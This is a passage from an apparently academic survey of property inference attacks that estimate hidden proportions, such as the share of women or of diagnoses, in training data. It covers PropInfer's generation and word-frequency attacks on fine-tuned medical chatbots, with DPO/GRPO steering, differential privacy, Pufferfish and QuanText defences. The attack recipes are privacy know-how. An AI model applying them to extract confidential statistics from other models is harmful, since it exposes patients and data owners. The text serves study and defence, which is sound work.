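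The age classifier was only about 80% accurate, which probably explains much of that last error. If it is equally accurate for both age groups and the true share of young people is 30%, it will label 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 38% of people as young. An attacker who knows the classifier's error rates can reverse the calculation: (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 30%. In another test, the attacker used a ready-made sex classifier and estimated that the generators' training data contained 59% men, when the true share was 30%. The same classifier labelled 56% of the real training photographs as men, so almost all of the error came from the classifier rather than the generators.

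Zhou and colleagues also used the inferred share of men to raise the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.52 to 0.61. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the counting method to models that generate networks of connected points, letting an attacker estimate properties such as the average number of connections per point.

### The share of women in ChatDoctor

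Huang and colleagues adapted the method to chatbots in PropInfer, a benchmark they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. They selected conversations with words such as "daughter" or "pregnant", had the language model GPT-4o label each patient as female or male, and dropped the unclear cases. From about half of the remaining 29,791 conversations, they drew training sets of 6,500 in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They then fine-tuned Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, base models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters each. This produced nine chatbots to attack for each base model and fine-tuning mode.

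The *generation attack* needs only the ability to send prompts and has three steps.

1. **Generate.** The attacker asks the chatbot to continue a message that begins, for example, "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." The attacker uses three such prompts and collects 2,000 texts for each.
2. **Label.** GPT-4o labels the patient in each text as female, male or unclear.
3. **Count.** The attacker discards the unclear texts, works out the share of female patients for each prompt, and averages the three shares.

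The *word-frequency attack* also requires shadow models. The attacker fine-tunes five or six chatbots for each of seven shares of women in the training data, from 20% to 80%, and has each chatbot write about 100,000 texts per prompt. For every word, the attacker records the proportion of texts that contain it. A selection procedure then picks the words whose frequencies best track the share of women, and a meta-model learns to estimate that share from those frequencies.

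Huang and colleagues compared these attacks with two simpler ones. In one, the attacker asks the chatbot what percentage of the patients in its dataset were women. The other uses shadow models and measures *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts a text, on one set of conversations with women and another with men. This second attack is the language-model version of the accuracy tests that Suri and Evans used on classifiers.

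The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three true shares. An attacker who ignores the chatbot and always guesses 50% has an average error of 13.3 points.

| Attack | Llama-1, answers only | Llama-1, whole conversation | Pythia, answers only | Pythia, whole conversation | Llama-3, answers only | Llama-3, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 17.8 | 2.6 | 26.8 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
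| Word frequency | 8.5 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Perplexity | 20.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Direct question | 15.3 | 16.4 | no output | no output | 13.0 | 12.7 |

When a chatbot had learned whole conversations, counting its invented patients worked very well. By Suri and Evans's measure, an estimate with an error of two percentage points around a true share of 50% is as informative as 0.25 / 0.02² = 625 real records. With only 500 generated texts, the error for Llama-3 was already below two points. A random sample of 500 real conversations would typically be off by about the same amount, so the invented patients were nearly as informative as real ones. With 1,000 texts, the error was below four points for all three base models.

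When a chatbot had been trained only on the answers, counting gave worse estimates than guessing. For Llama-1, the average error was 36.5 points when the true share of women was 30%, 15.5 points when it was 50%, and 1.5 points when it was 70%. The errors suggest that the chatbot wrote about women roughly two thirds of the time, whatever the hospital's data looked like, and that the small error at 70% was a coincidence. Training had never taught it to write patients' messages, so it presumably wrote them much as the base model would.

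#### What the words reveal

The word-frequency attack did better on these chatbots because the doctors' answers also differ between female and male patients. For Llama-1 and Llama-3, its error was about two thirds that of guessing. For Pythia, it was hardly better than guessing.

In chat-completion mode, the most useful words were obvious ones, such as "his", "her" and "female". In question-answering mode, the list for Llama-3 included "cigarette" and "quit", which both became rarer as the share of women rose. Doctors in this dataset may have advised men about smoking more often than women. Removing every pronoun and mention of sex from the training data would leave such clues in place.

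These words also differ a great deal between base models, so the attack is less accurate if the attacker doesn't know which one the hospital used. The attack also takes much more computing time than counting. Fine-tuning 35 shadow models at 1.5 to 3 hours each takes 50 to 105 hours on a pair of graphics processors, not including the time to generate text from them.

The word-frequency attack may be somewhat less accurate than this test suggests, because the true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% were all among those the attacker had used for shadow models. For the three Llama-1 chatbots that had learned whole conversations with 50% women, the error was exactly zero, which suggests that the meta-model was outputting one of the shares it was trained on. The attack would probably be less accurate for a hospital whose patients were 43% women.

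The test used only conversations that revealed the patient's sex, which hides another limitation of both attacks, because many real conversations don't reveal it. If women reveal their sex more often, for example because they ask about pregnancy, they will make up a larger share of the patients whose sex is revealed than of all patients. The attacker would then overestimate the share of women, even if the chatbot had learned its data well.

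### How common a diagnosis is

Huang and colleagues tested whether the generation attack could estimate the share of patients with particular concerns in a larger set of 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders accounted for 5.1% of the conversations, digestive disorders for 12.7%, and childbirth, including pregnancy and infertility, for 10.6%. The table gives the attack's errors in percentage points, along with the errors from counting texts generated by the base models before fine-tuning.

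| Base model and training | Mental disorders | Digestive disorders | Childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, no fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama-1, answers only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-1, whole conversation | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Pythia, no fine-tuning | 1.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Pythia, answers only | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Pythia, whole conversation | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3, no fine-tuning | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
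| Llama-3, answers only | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3, whole conversation | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Training the model to predict only the doctors' answers protected information about illness less than information about sex, because a doctor's answer usually discusses the illness too. A hospital that needs a chatbot only to answer questions could use this mode as an easy precaution against revealing what share of its patients are women, but should not rely on it to hide its patients' illnesses.

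The attack failed to estimate the share of childbirth patients accurately. The true share was 10.6%, and the base models' estimates were off by about ten points, which suggests that they hardly ever wrote about such patients. Fine-tuning changed this only partly. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had discouraged the base models from writing about sensitive subjects such as abortion. That is plausible for Llama-3, which its developer had trained as an assistant, but Llama-1 and Pythia showed the same gap without having been trained to follow instructions. The prompts may instead have led the models to write about other complaints. An attacker could use shadow models to measure and correct for such biases, but for diagnoses, Huang and colleagues tested only the black-box attack, which does not use them.

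The results for the other two diagnoses are weaker evidence than those for sex. Every chatbot in this test learned from the same 50,000 conversations, so the test can't show whether the estimates rise and fall with the true share. Guessing 10% for each of the three diagnoses would have been off by 2.7 points on average. The attack on chatbots that had learned whole conversations was off by 2.3 points for Llama-3 and by 3.3 and 3.4 points for the other two. The 10% guess benefits from hindsight, but it shows that an error of two or three points is weak evidence of a successful attack when the true share is small. If 1% of a hospital's patients had HIV, even the smallest error in the table, 0.6 points, would be more than half of the true share.

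### Subsampling and temperature

The most obvious defence is to change the data before training. In *subsampling*, the hospital drops records until the share with the sensitive property reaches a chosen value, such as 50%. The attack then works as well as before but finds the chosen share instead of the original one. However, the hospital loses data. With 6,500 conversations, 30% of them from women, it would have to drop 2,600 to reach an even split. Huang and colleagues suggest instead giving some records more weight in training, but they did not test this.

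A hospital can also change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the chatbot picks tokens. At temperature *T*, the chance of picking a token is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the next token determines the patient's sex, and the model gives "female" a probability of 30% and "male" 70%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chatbot picks "female" 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 16% of the time, and at 1.5, 36% of the time. A temperature below 1 therefore increases the majority's share, and one above 1 brings the shares closer together.

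Huang and colleagues tested the generation attack on Llama-3 chatbots fine-tuned on whole conversations. The table shows the attack's estimates of the share of women in the training data.

| True share | Temperature 0.5 | 1 (no defence) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.0% | 35.5% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| 50% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 86.9% | 69.6% | 64.5% | 68.7% |

Changing the temperature shifted the estimates, but their order stayed the same at every setting. An attacker who knows the temperature could therefore run shadow models at the same setting and use them to correct the distorted estimates. The researchers expect the defence to fail against such an attacker, or against one who has the model's weights. It also fails when the service lets users set the temperature.

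### Training the chatbot to invent a different mix

*QuanText* notes that most defences against property inference protect classifiers. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), who also developed PropInfer, proposed one for chatbots in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. It steers the share of women in generated texts towards a target, using two methods that developers use to make chatbots helpful and polite. The hospital applies these methods after fine-tuning and does not need the patient records.

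*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. The hospital lets its chatbot write texts, labels the patients and counts. If the share of women is below the target, the hospital prefers texts about women and rejects texts about men. If it is above the target, the hospital does the reverse. For a preferred text *y*⁺ and a rejected text *y*⁻, training minimises

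−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻) ) ] ),

where π₀ is the probability the chatbot gave a text before this training and π is the probability it gives now. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start π equals π₀, so the square bracket is zero. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39 and the loss falls. The pairs do not change during training, so the chatbot can overshoot the target. The hospital has to try several settings and keep the version that comes closest.

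*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) uses fresh texts at every step. The chatbot writes a group of 500, and the hospital counts the women. If their share is more than three points below the target, every text about a woman earns a reward of 1 and every text about a man earns 0. If the share is more than three points above, the rewards are reversed. Each text then gets a score,

*A* = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

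If 30% of the texts are about women and the target is 50%, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46. Texts about women then score about +1.5 and texts about men about −0.65. Training makes texts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, but limits how much the chatbot can change in one step. This repeats until the share of texts about women is within three percentage points of the target.

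Training with DPO took less than half an hour on two graphics processors, while GRPO typically took two to five hours on four.

### How well the steering worked

The main test used Llama-1 and the ChatDoctor conversations, with a target of 50% women. The table shows the results for chatbots that had learned whole conversations. Each error is the gap, in percentage points, between the estimated share of women and the true share in the original data, so a higher error means better protection. Guessing 50% gives an error of about 13 points.

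| Defence | Generation attack | Word-frequency attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Subsampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

DPO and GRPO both made the generation attack useless, but the word-frequency attack still beat guessing by a wide margin. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the defence steering how often the chatbot writes about women but controlling its choice of words only indirectly. But for chatbots that had learned only the answers, the word-frequency attack no longer beat guessing, because its error rose from 10.0 points to 13.9 with DPO and 28.8 with GRPO.

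Subsampling was the best all-round defence in this test because it made both attacks no better than guessing, with no measurable loss of quality. However, the quality score might miss harm done by a defence, since it doesn't register the benefit of fine-tuning. It measures how close the chatbot's answers are in meaning to doctors' answers to 500 questions, and Llama-1 scored 0.846 even before it was fine-tuned on ChatDoctor conversations.

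A second dataset, on medical calculations, gives better evidence about quality. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen-2.5 from 17% to 37%. In chat-completion mode, accuracy stayed at 37% with DPO and GRPO but fell to 35% with subsampling and 31% with a changed temperature. The dataset gives less evidence about confidentiality, because even without a defence, both attacks did little better than always guessing the same value. The attacker had to estimate whether 3%, 5% or 7% of the records used a certain equation for kidney function. Both attacks were off by about one percentage point, compared with 1.3 for always guessing 5%.

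#### Other prompts

The hospital had trained its chatbots on the same three prompts that the attacker used, so Huang and colleagues tried four new prompts on the ChatDoctor models that had learned whole conversations. With the new prompts, the generation attack's average error was 4.2 points without a defence, 11.7 with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO. Both defences were weaker than they had been against the original prompts.

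The protection was weakest when the attacker's prompt differed more from the original wording. With a prompt that asked the chatbot to imagine someone explaining their health concerns during a consultation, GRPO raised the error only from 2.6 to 4.6 points. An attacker can try as many prompts as the service allows. The hospital could include more kinds of prompt in training, but it can't anticipate all of them.

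#### Several diagnoses at once

The researchers also steered two diagnoses at once, with a target of 5% for each. For digestive disorders, whose true share was 12.7%, the attack's error rose from 0.8 points to 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. For mental disorders, the defence made the attacker's estimate more accurate, because the target was almost the same as the true share of 5.1%. The error fell from 2.9 points to 0.6 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO.

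If a hospital bases the defence's target on national statistics, an attacker who knows about the defence learns only those statistics and can't tell whether the hospital matches them. But if the hospital bases the target on its own patients, even roughly, the defence reveals the information it was meant to hide.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The attackers in these tests did not adapt their attacks to DPO or GRPO. A hospital could not rely on that for long, and the published results already contain some clues a better-informed attacker might use.

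If the chatbots steered with DPO had always written about women 50% of the time, the average error would have been 13.3 points. The actual error was 17.4 points, so chatbots trained on 30% women must have tended to end up slightly above 50%, and those trained on 70% women slightly below. An attacker who knew this could take a result above 50% as a sign that the training data contained fewer women. The word frequencies on the new prompts also suggest this reversal. Without a defence, "his" became rarer as the share of women in the training data rose, with a correlation of −0.93. After DPO, the correlation was +0.54, though with so few chatbots this could be chance.

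The frequency of "her" is a more reliable clue, because its correlation with the true share stayed above 0.9 with both methods. An attacker could apply the same defence to the shadow models and train the meta-model on the signal that remains. This would take more computing but no new ideas. It is probably the most important test that nobody has reported.

An attacker with the chatbot's weights might do even better. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and stores what the model learns in a small additional file called an adapter. Developers often share adapters publicly. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) shows that an attacker can recover the subject area of the training data from an adapter alone. Estimating the share of women in medical conversations is much harder than finding out that a model was trained on them, and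 neither PropInfer nor the defence paper tested an attack that uses the weights.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to larger and newer models. All the base models had about seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026. When the three models in the PropInfer tests were trained on whole conversations, the newest, Llama-3, leaked the share of women most precisely, which might mean that better models reproduce their training data more faithfully. But a model with more safety training might refuse to write as a patient, or have stronger tendencies that distort the count.

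### Hiding bias from auditors

Huang and colleagues warn that their defence could conceal facts that ought to be public, such as demographic bias in the training data. Zhou and colleagues proposed the counting attack partly as a way for auditors to find such bias. If a hospital trained a chatbot on data in which 30% of the patients were women, then steered it to generate 50% women, an auditor who counted the women among its invented patients would wrongly conclude that the training data were balanced.

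The steering changes which patients the chatbot writes about, but it adds no evidence about women's illnesses. If the chatbot gives women worse advice because its training data included too few of them, steering probably won't fix that. An auditor can't detect the worse advice from the share of women in generated texts and would have to inspect the original records or test the chatbot's advice on women and men separately.

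## Differential privacy and guarantees designed for aggregate secrets

Nobody has proved that the chatbot defences would withstand an attack designed to get around them. *Differential privacy* does come with a proof that covers every possible attack, but it protects single records. A method *M* that involves some randomness, such as a training algorithm that adds noise, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

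Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

If we ignore δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions, changing one patient's record can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1 and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1.

### Why protecting records does not protect a ratio

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 training records. Reducing the share of women from 50% to 20% means changing 3,000 records, and differential privacy allows each change to multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε. With ε = 1, the guarantee therefore allows a result to be up to e^3000 times as likely under one ratio as under the other. That number has 1,303 digits, so the guarantee sets no practical limit.

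A simple count illustrates the problem. A hospital can satisfy the definition with δ = 0 by publishing its number of women plus random noise that averages 1/ε in size. With ε = 1, a true count of 5,000 might become 4,999 or 5,002, which still reveals the share of women to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. To bring the factor for all 3,000 changes down to e, the hospital must set ε to 1/3,000. The noise would then average 3,000 women, which is too much for the count to be useful.

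Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) explain in *Attribute Privacy* that differential privacy is designed to let people learn about a population without exposing individuals. If a differentially private study shows that smokers get more lung disease, it reveals something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the data.

The guarantee does extend to small groups. Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, note that the guarantee is useful only while the group is small compared with the dataset. If the secret is whether the data include ten patients with a rare disease, ε = 0.1 limits the factor to e, or about 2.7. A strict setting can therefore protect against attacks that test whether a small group is present, but it does not hide the share of women in the data.

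### What noise did in tests

Noise might still confuse an attacker in practice, even without a guarantee. Ateniese and colleagues tested this and concluded that noise would not stop the attack, but Suri and colleagues point out that the attacker and the owner in that test shared some records, which may have helped the attack.

Suri and colleagues therefore ran new tests with separate records, using their KL-divergence attack. For differential privacy, they trained models with DP-SGD, the standard method, which limits each record's influence on a training step and then adds random noise. They also tried two other defences, randomly flipping a share of the training labels and *adversarial training*, which slightly alters the training images to maximise the model's error so that the model becomes less sensitive to small changes.

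The table shows how often the attack correctly told 50% from 20%, and its average accuracy at telling 50% from ten other shares.

| Data, targeted share and defence | Accuracy of the model | Attack, 50% or 20% | Attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women: no defence | 77.9% | 89.8% | 82.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 77.0% | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
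| 20% of labels flipped | 77.3% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| 40% of labels flipped | 74.9% | 66.4% | 70.0% |
| Hand X-rays, younger children: no defence | 65.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 64.3% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| Celebrity photographs, women: no defence | 91.6% | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 90.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| Adversarial training, weak | 90.4% | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial training, medium | 88.5% | 95.4% | 88.3% |
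| Adversarial training, strong | 75.7% | 76.6% | 58.9% |

Differential privacy did not stop the attack when the attacker trained the shadow models with the same noise as the target. Average accuracy was then 86.4% for ε = 1 and 91.5% for ε = 0.12, which is higher than with no defence. This attacker is realistic, because organisations that use differential privacy often publish their settings. The defence seemed to help when the attacker trained the shadow models without noise, although the stricter setting, ε = 0.12, protected less than ε = 1. But without the noise, the shadow models differed from the target for reasons unrelated to the share of women.

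Suri and colleagues don't explain why accuracy rose above the undefended level. One possibility is that noise makes a network behave like a simpler model, and simple models leaked more in their other tests. The leaked-sample equivalent followed a slightly different pattern, falling from 4.2 records to 2.9 with ε = 1 and rising to 4.8 with ε = 0.12. By either measure, a lot of information still leaked.

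Adversarial training made the leak worse until the distortion was strong enough to severely reduce the model's accuracy. At the strongest setting, average attack accuracy fell to 58.9%, but the model's own accuracy dropped by 16 points. Flipping 40% of the photographs' labels left the model barely better than guessing. Across their experiments, Suri and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to leak more, with a correlation above 0.55. Much of the protection from noise seems to come from preventing the model from learning.

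Hospitals may still have good reason to use record-level noise, since it can make patients' images harder to reconstruct from model updates. However, the noise reduces accuracy. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that two existing methods left a model trained on COVID-19 images only 42% and 45% accurate at ε = 1. The paper's own method, which adds more noise for the images that are easiest to reconstruct, reached 59%. Extra noise for those images wouldn't do much to hide a ratio, because ordinary records contribute to a ratio as much as unusual ones.

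### Protecting a whole hospital

Differential privacy can hide a hospital's property ratio if the protected unit is a whole client. *D* and *D*′ are then two federations that differ only in what one hospital contributes. Changing that hospital from 50% women to 20% counts as one change, however many patients it has, so the factor is only e^ε. If δ = 0 and both ratios are equally likely beforehand, no attacker can guess the correct one more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 73% for ε = 1 and 52% for ε = 0.1. The ratio across the whole federation gets much less protection, because changing it at all 20 hospitals allows a factor of e^(20ε).

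If the hospitals trust the server, it can add the noise for them. It shrinks any update larger than a fixed size *C*, averages the updates, and adds noise with standard deviation

σ = *mC*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of clients and *m* is the *noise multiplier*. One client can shift the average by about *C*/*n*, so *m* compares the noise with the most that one client can do. For the same *m*, four hospitals need 250 times as much noise in their average as 1,000 phones do. If the hospitals don't trust the server, they have to add noise before sending their updates or hide them with secure aggregation, which adds no noise to the sum.

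#### A test on brain scans

In *Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning*, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026) tested server-side noise on a model that sorts brain scans into four stages of Alzheimer's disease. They divided 5,120 public images among simulated hospitals.

Their *client inference attack* is meant to reveal whether a particular hospital took part in training. In their example, a pharmaceutical company belongs to a consortium, and only the server has the full list of members. The company has scans that resemble the target hospital's and tests each new version of the model on them. If the model does well, the hospital probably took part. This is membership inference against a whole client rather than property inference, but a formal client-level guarantee would limit both.

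In the main test, three hospitals trained a model for 20 rounds. The target hospital was distinctive, with mild dementia in 28% of its images, compared with 7% of the attacker's and 11% of the third hospital's. The attacker had a tenth of the target's training images, with random noise added. The researchers trained the model once with the target and once without it, then measured how well the attacker's scores separated the two cases.

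They compared two kinds of noise. The first was the standard kind, with *m* = 0.01 and *C* = 5. The second kind was inspired by *metric privacy*, a variant of differential privacy that gives weaker protection to datasets that are further apart. The second kind divides the standard noise by *d*, the largest distance between any two hospitals' models in that round.

| Noise | Model accuracy, four similar hospitals | Model accuracy, three hospitals including the target | Attack AUC |
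|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 94.8% | 0.89 |
| Standard | 88.1% | 63.7% | 0.40 |
| Divided by distance | 90.5% | 79.4% | 0.49 |

Both kinds of noise reduced the attack to roughly the level of guessing, and in the three-hospital test the distance-based kind reduced the model's accuracy by about half as much as the other. But the evidence on the attack is limited to one training run with the target and one without, and the 20 scores from each run are not independent because they come from successive versions of the same model.

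According to the paper's text, the distance-based noise increases when the distance is above 1, but the paper's formula and algorithm both divide by the distance, which reduces the noise. An unusual hospital whose model is far from the others would therefore get less noise when it needs more.

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for their method or report a value of ε. Even for the standard noise, the formal guarantee would be meaningless, because ε is over 5,000 for each round with *m* = 0.01 and a δ of one in 100,000. They recommend a larger multiplier to anyone who needs a formal guarantee, but in their tests with four similar hospitals, accuracy fell to 45% with *m* = 0.05 and 41% with *m* = 0.1, whereas always answering "no dementia" would have been right about half the time.

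Even a multiplier of *m* = 1 would give an ε of about 4 per round. The consortium would need 400 hospitals to use that multiplier without adding more noise to the average than in the four-hospital test. A formal client-level guarantee may suit a federation of many thousands of phones, but it is unrealistic for most hospital consortia.

### Guarantees for a chosen secret

A hospital that only wants to hide its share of HIV patients doesn't need to hide everything else it contributed. *Pufferfish*, a general framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2014, lets the data owner choose what to protect. The owner specifies three things:

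- a set of possible secrets, such as "20% of our patients have HIV"
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as 20% and 50%
- a set Θ of probability distributions that the data might have come from, which represents what the attacker might believe.

A method *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-Pufferfish privacy if, for every distribution θ in Θ, every chosen pair of secrets *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ that are both possible under θ, and every set *T* of outputs,

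Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *T* | *s*ᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *T* | *s*ⱼ, θ] + δ.

The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, except that the dataset *X* is random. The formula compares all the datasets in which 20% of patients have HIV with all those in which 50% do, weighting each dataset by its probability under θ.

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings introduced *attribute privacy*, which applies Pufferfish to the columns of a dataset. It has two versions. *Dataset* attribute privacy protects a fact about the actual records, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. *Distributional* attribute privacy protects a fact about the population the records came from. A company might want this if the make-up of its customers would reveal its marketing strategy.

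#### An example with four patients

One way to satisfy these definitions is the *Wasserstein mechanism*, which calculates how much the secret can affect a published figure and adds enough noise to hide the effect. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings illustrate it with four people and two yes-or-no attributes. In a medical version of their example, a clinic wants to publish how many of four patients have a cough without revealing how many have HIV. The attacker believes the chance of a cough is between 40% and 60%, both for patients with HIV and for those without.

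The secret has the greatest effect if the chance is 40% with HIV and 60% without. The number of patients with a cough then has these probabilities:

| Patients with a cough | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has HIV | 2.6% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 13.0% |
| All four have HIV | 13.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.6% |

Shifting some probability from each count to the one below turns the first row into the second. The distance *W* is the farthest any probability has to move, which here is one step. The clinic adds noise with an average size of *W*/ε, or one patient when ε = 1. Differential privacy for a group of four would require noise averaging four patients.

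How much less noise the clinic can add depends on the assumed beliefs. If the chance of a cough could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, *W* is 2. If it could be anything, *W* is 4, and the clinic does no better than with group privacy. If the clinic assumes too narrow a range and the true chance lies outside it, the guarantee may fail.

Adding patients would not solve the problem, because the secret affects the count more as the dataset grows. With 10,000 patients and the original beliefs, the clinic should expect 6,000 coughs if nobody had HIV and 4,000 if everybody did, so the noise would have to average about 2,000 patients when ε = 1.

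Calculating *W* for every pair of secrets is usually too slow for real datasets, so Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings also give a faster method, designed mainly for averages of normally distributed data. This method requires no noise if the published figure is only weakly related to the secret, because random variation between patients already hides the connection.

#### Distribution privacy

Chen and Ohrimenko adapted a related definition called *distribution privacy*. The owner directly lists pairs of distributions that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, and the inequality must hold for each pair. In their census example, a government wants to prevent anyone from estimating the share of low earners too precisely, so it can choose pairs of distributions in which that share differs only slightly. If the clinic wanted to hide only differences of up to ten percentage points in its share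 of HIV patients, the expected number of coughs would differ by at most 200, and the noise could shrink from about 2,000 patients to roughly 200.

Distribution privacy still requires assumptions about the attacker's beliefs, but fewer than distributional attribute privacy does. The data owner has to model only the sensitive properties, rather than how every column relates to the others. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that an expert in the field can supply this model.

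They also reduce the noise by ignoring unlikely outcomes. In one example, a published figure can be 1, 2, 3 or 100, and the probability that it is 100 is 20% under one distribution and 10% under the other. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 10% of the probability from 100 down to 3, so the full distance is 97. If the owner ignores that 10%, the distance falls to 1, but δ is then 0.1, which means the guarantee could fail a tenth of the time. A hospital would want to ignore far less.

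In tests on census statistics, these methods made a property inference attack less accurate and kept the statistics much more useful than group differential privacy did. Suri and colleagues point out that the methods do not apply to trained machine learning models. The owner of a cough count can calculate how HIV affects it, but nobody knows how to calculate how the mix of patients affects every weight in a neural network.

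A useful output may also have to reveal something about the group it describes. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies attribute privacy to advertising statistics, where the secret might be the share of an audience with a sensitive attribute, and argues that any minimally useful advertising system will reveal something new about its audiences. In practice, designers then have to choose which facts to hide.

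### Rewriting a text dataset before release

A hospital can also alter its data before anyone trains a model on it. *QuanText* describes a method for text such as conversations between patients and doctors. The method changes the sensitive attribute together with any related attributes that the data's owner lists. If the hospital only deleted conversations about diabetes, the patients' ages might still reveal how common diabetes is.

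1. **Learn how the attributes are related.** The hospital uses a similar public dataset to model, for example, how diagnosis varies with age.
2. **Create alternatives.** It generates γ candidate distributions for each part of that model. With sex as the only attribute, these are simply γ different shares of women.
3. **Measure the real data.** A language model labels each conversation, and the hospital calculates the true distribution.
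4. **Choose at random.** The hospital finds the *k* candidates closest to the truth and picks one of them by chance.
5. **Rewrite.** It assigns new attributes to the conversations so that the whole dataset matches the chosen distribution, with as few changes as possible. A language model then rewrites every conversation, reusing relevant phrases from the original.

Suppose 30% of the patients are women, γ is 8 and *k* is 2. If the two closest candidates are 25% and 38%, the hospital publishes a dataset with one of these shares of women.

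#### The guarantee

Unlike Pufferfish, the method makes no assumption about what the attacker believes. With one attribute, it guarantees that seeing the released text multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the exact share by at most γ/*k*. If γ/*k* is 4, an attacker with a 1% chance beforehand would have at most a 4% chance afterward. But this bound covers only exact guesses, and the method deliberately picks a distribution near the truth, so an attacker could still guess a share close to the real one.

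The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attributes grows. The tests on tweets used three attributes: topic (with five possible values), stance and sentiment. The limit is then (γ/*k*)¹¹, or about 4 million when γ/*k* is 4. Since the secret was a percentage with two decimal places, even a blind guess would be right about once in 10,000 tries, so a factor of 4 million does not constrain an attacker. Of the six settings tested, only γ/*k* = 2 could give a meaningful limit.

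The proof also assumes that the language model always follows its instructions and that a text's style reveals nothing about its content. If style depends on content, the limit weakens by an amount the researchers could not estimate in practice.

#### Results and cost

The tests used 3,000 political tweets and sets of 600 conversations from ChatDoctor. The attacker labelled and counted the released texts, as in the generation attack on chatbots. For the share of tweets about legalising abortion, lowering γ/*k* from 12 to 2 increased the attacker's average error from about one percentage point to ten and reduced a score for the text's usefulness from 0.85 to 0.77. The results were similar for the other secrets, including patients' sex and diagnoses.

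In tests of two ways of generating text with differential privacy, the attacker's error stayed low and barely changed as ε varied from 1 to 4. With γ/*k* at 8 or below, QuanText hid the shares better and scored higher for usefulness. Releasing a random half of the texts gave almost no protection, because it leaves the shares nearly unchanged.

An error of ten percentage points would hide whether 5% or 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain diagnosis, but not whether 10% or 60% do. The tests also used only a simple attack. They did not include an attacker who knew about the method and could look for signs of rewriting, such as a phrase about stomach pain in a conversation labelled as a mental disorder.

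The usefulness score may understate how much usefulness medical data loses. It measures how closely the released texts resemble the originals in meaning, length and attributes, not whether they are medically correct. If the language model changes a patient's diagnosis, it also has to invent symptoms and advice to match. Researchers could not use the released text to study how common each illness is, since the method deliberately changes those figures.

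The method guarantees that further processing of the released text cannot reveal more about the original share than the text itself does. A hospital could therefore train a chatbot on the rewritten conversations, and an attacker who counted the patients the chatbot made up would find, at best, the altered share. The tests did not cover such a chatbot, which would also learn any medical errors the rewriting introduced.

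## Changing the training data or the training to hide a proportion

A hospital that releases a model but not the records behind it can try to hide a proportion without rewriting any records, either by choosing which ones to train on or by changing how the model learns. Researchers have judged such defences mostly by experiment, so the results depend heavily on how much the attacker in the experiment knew about the defence.

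### Re-sampling the records

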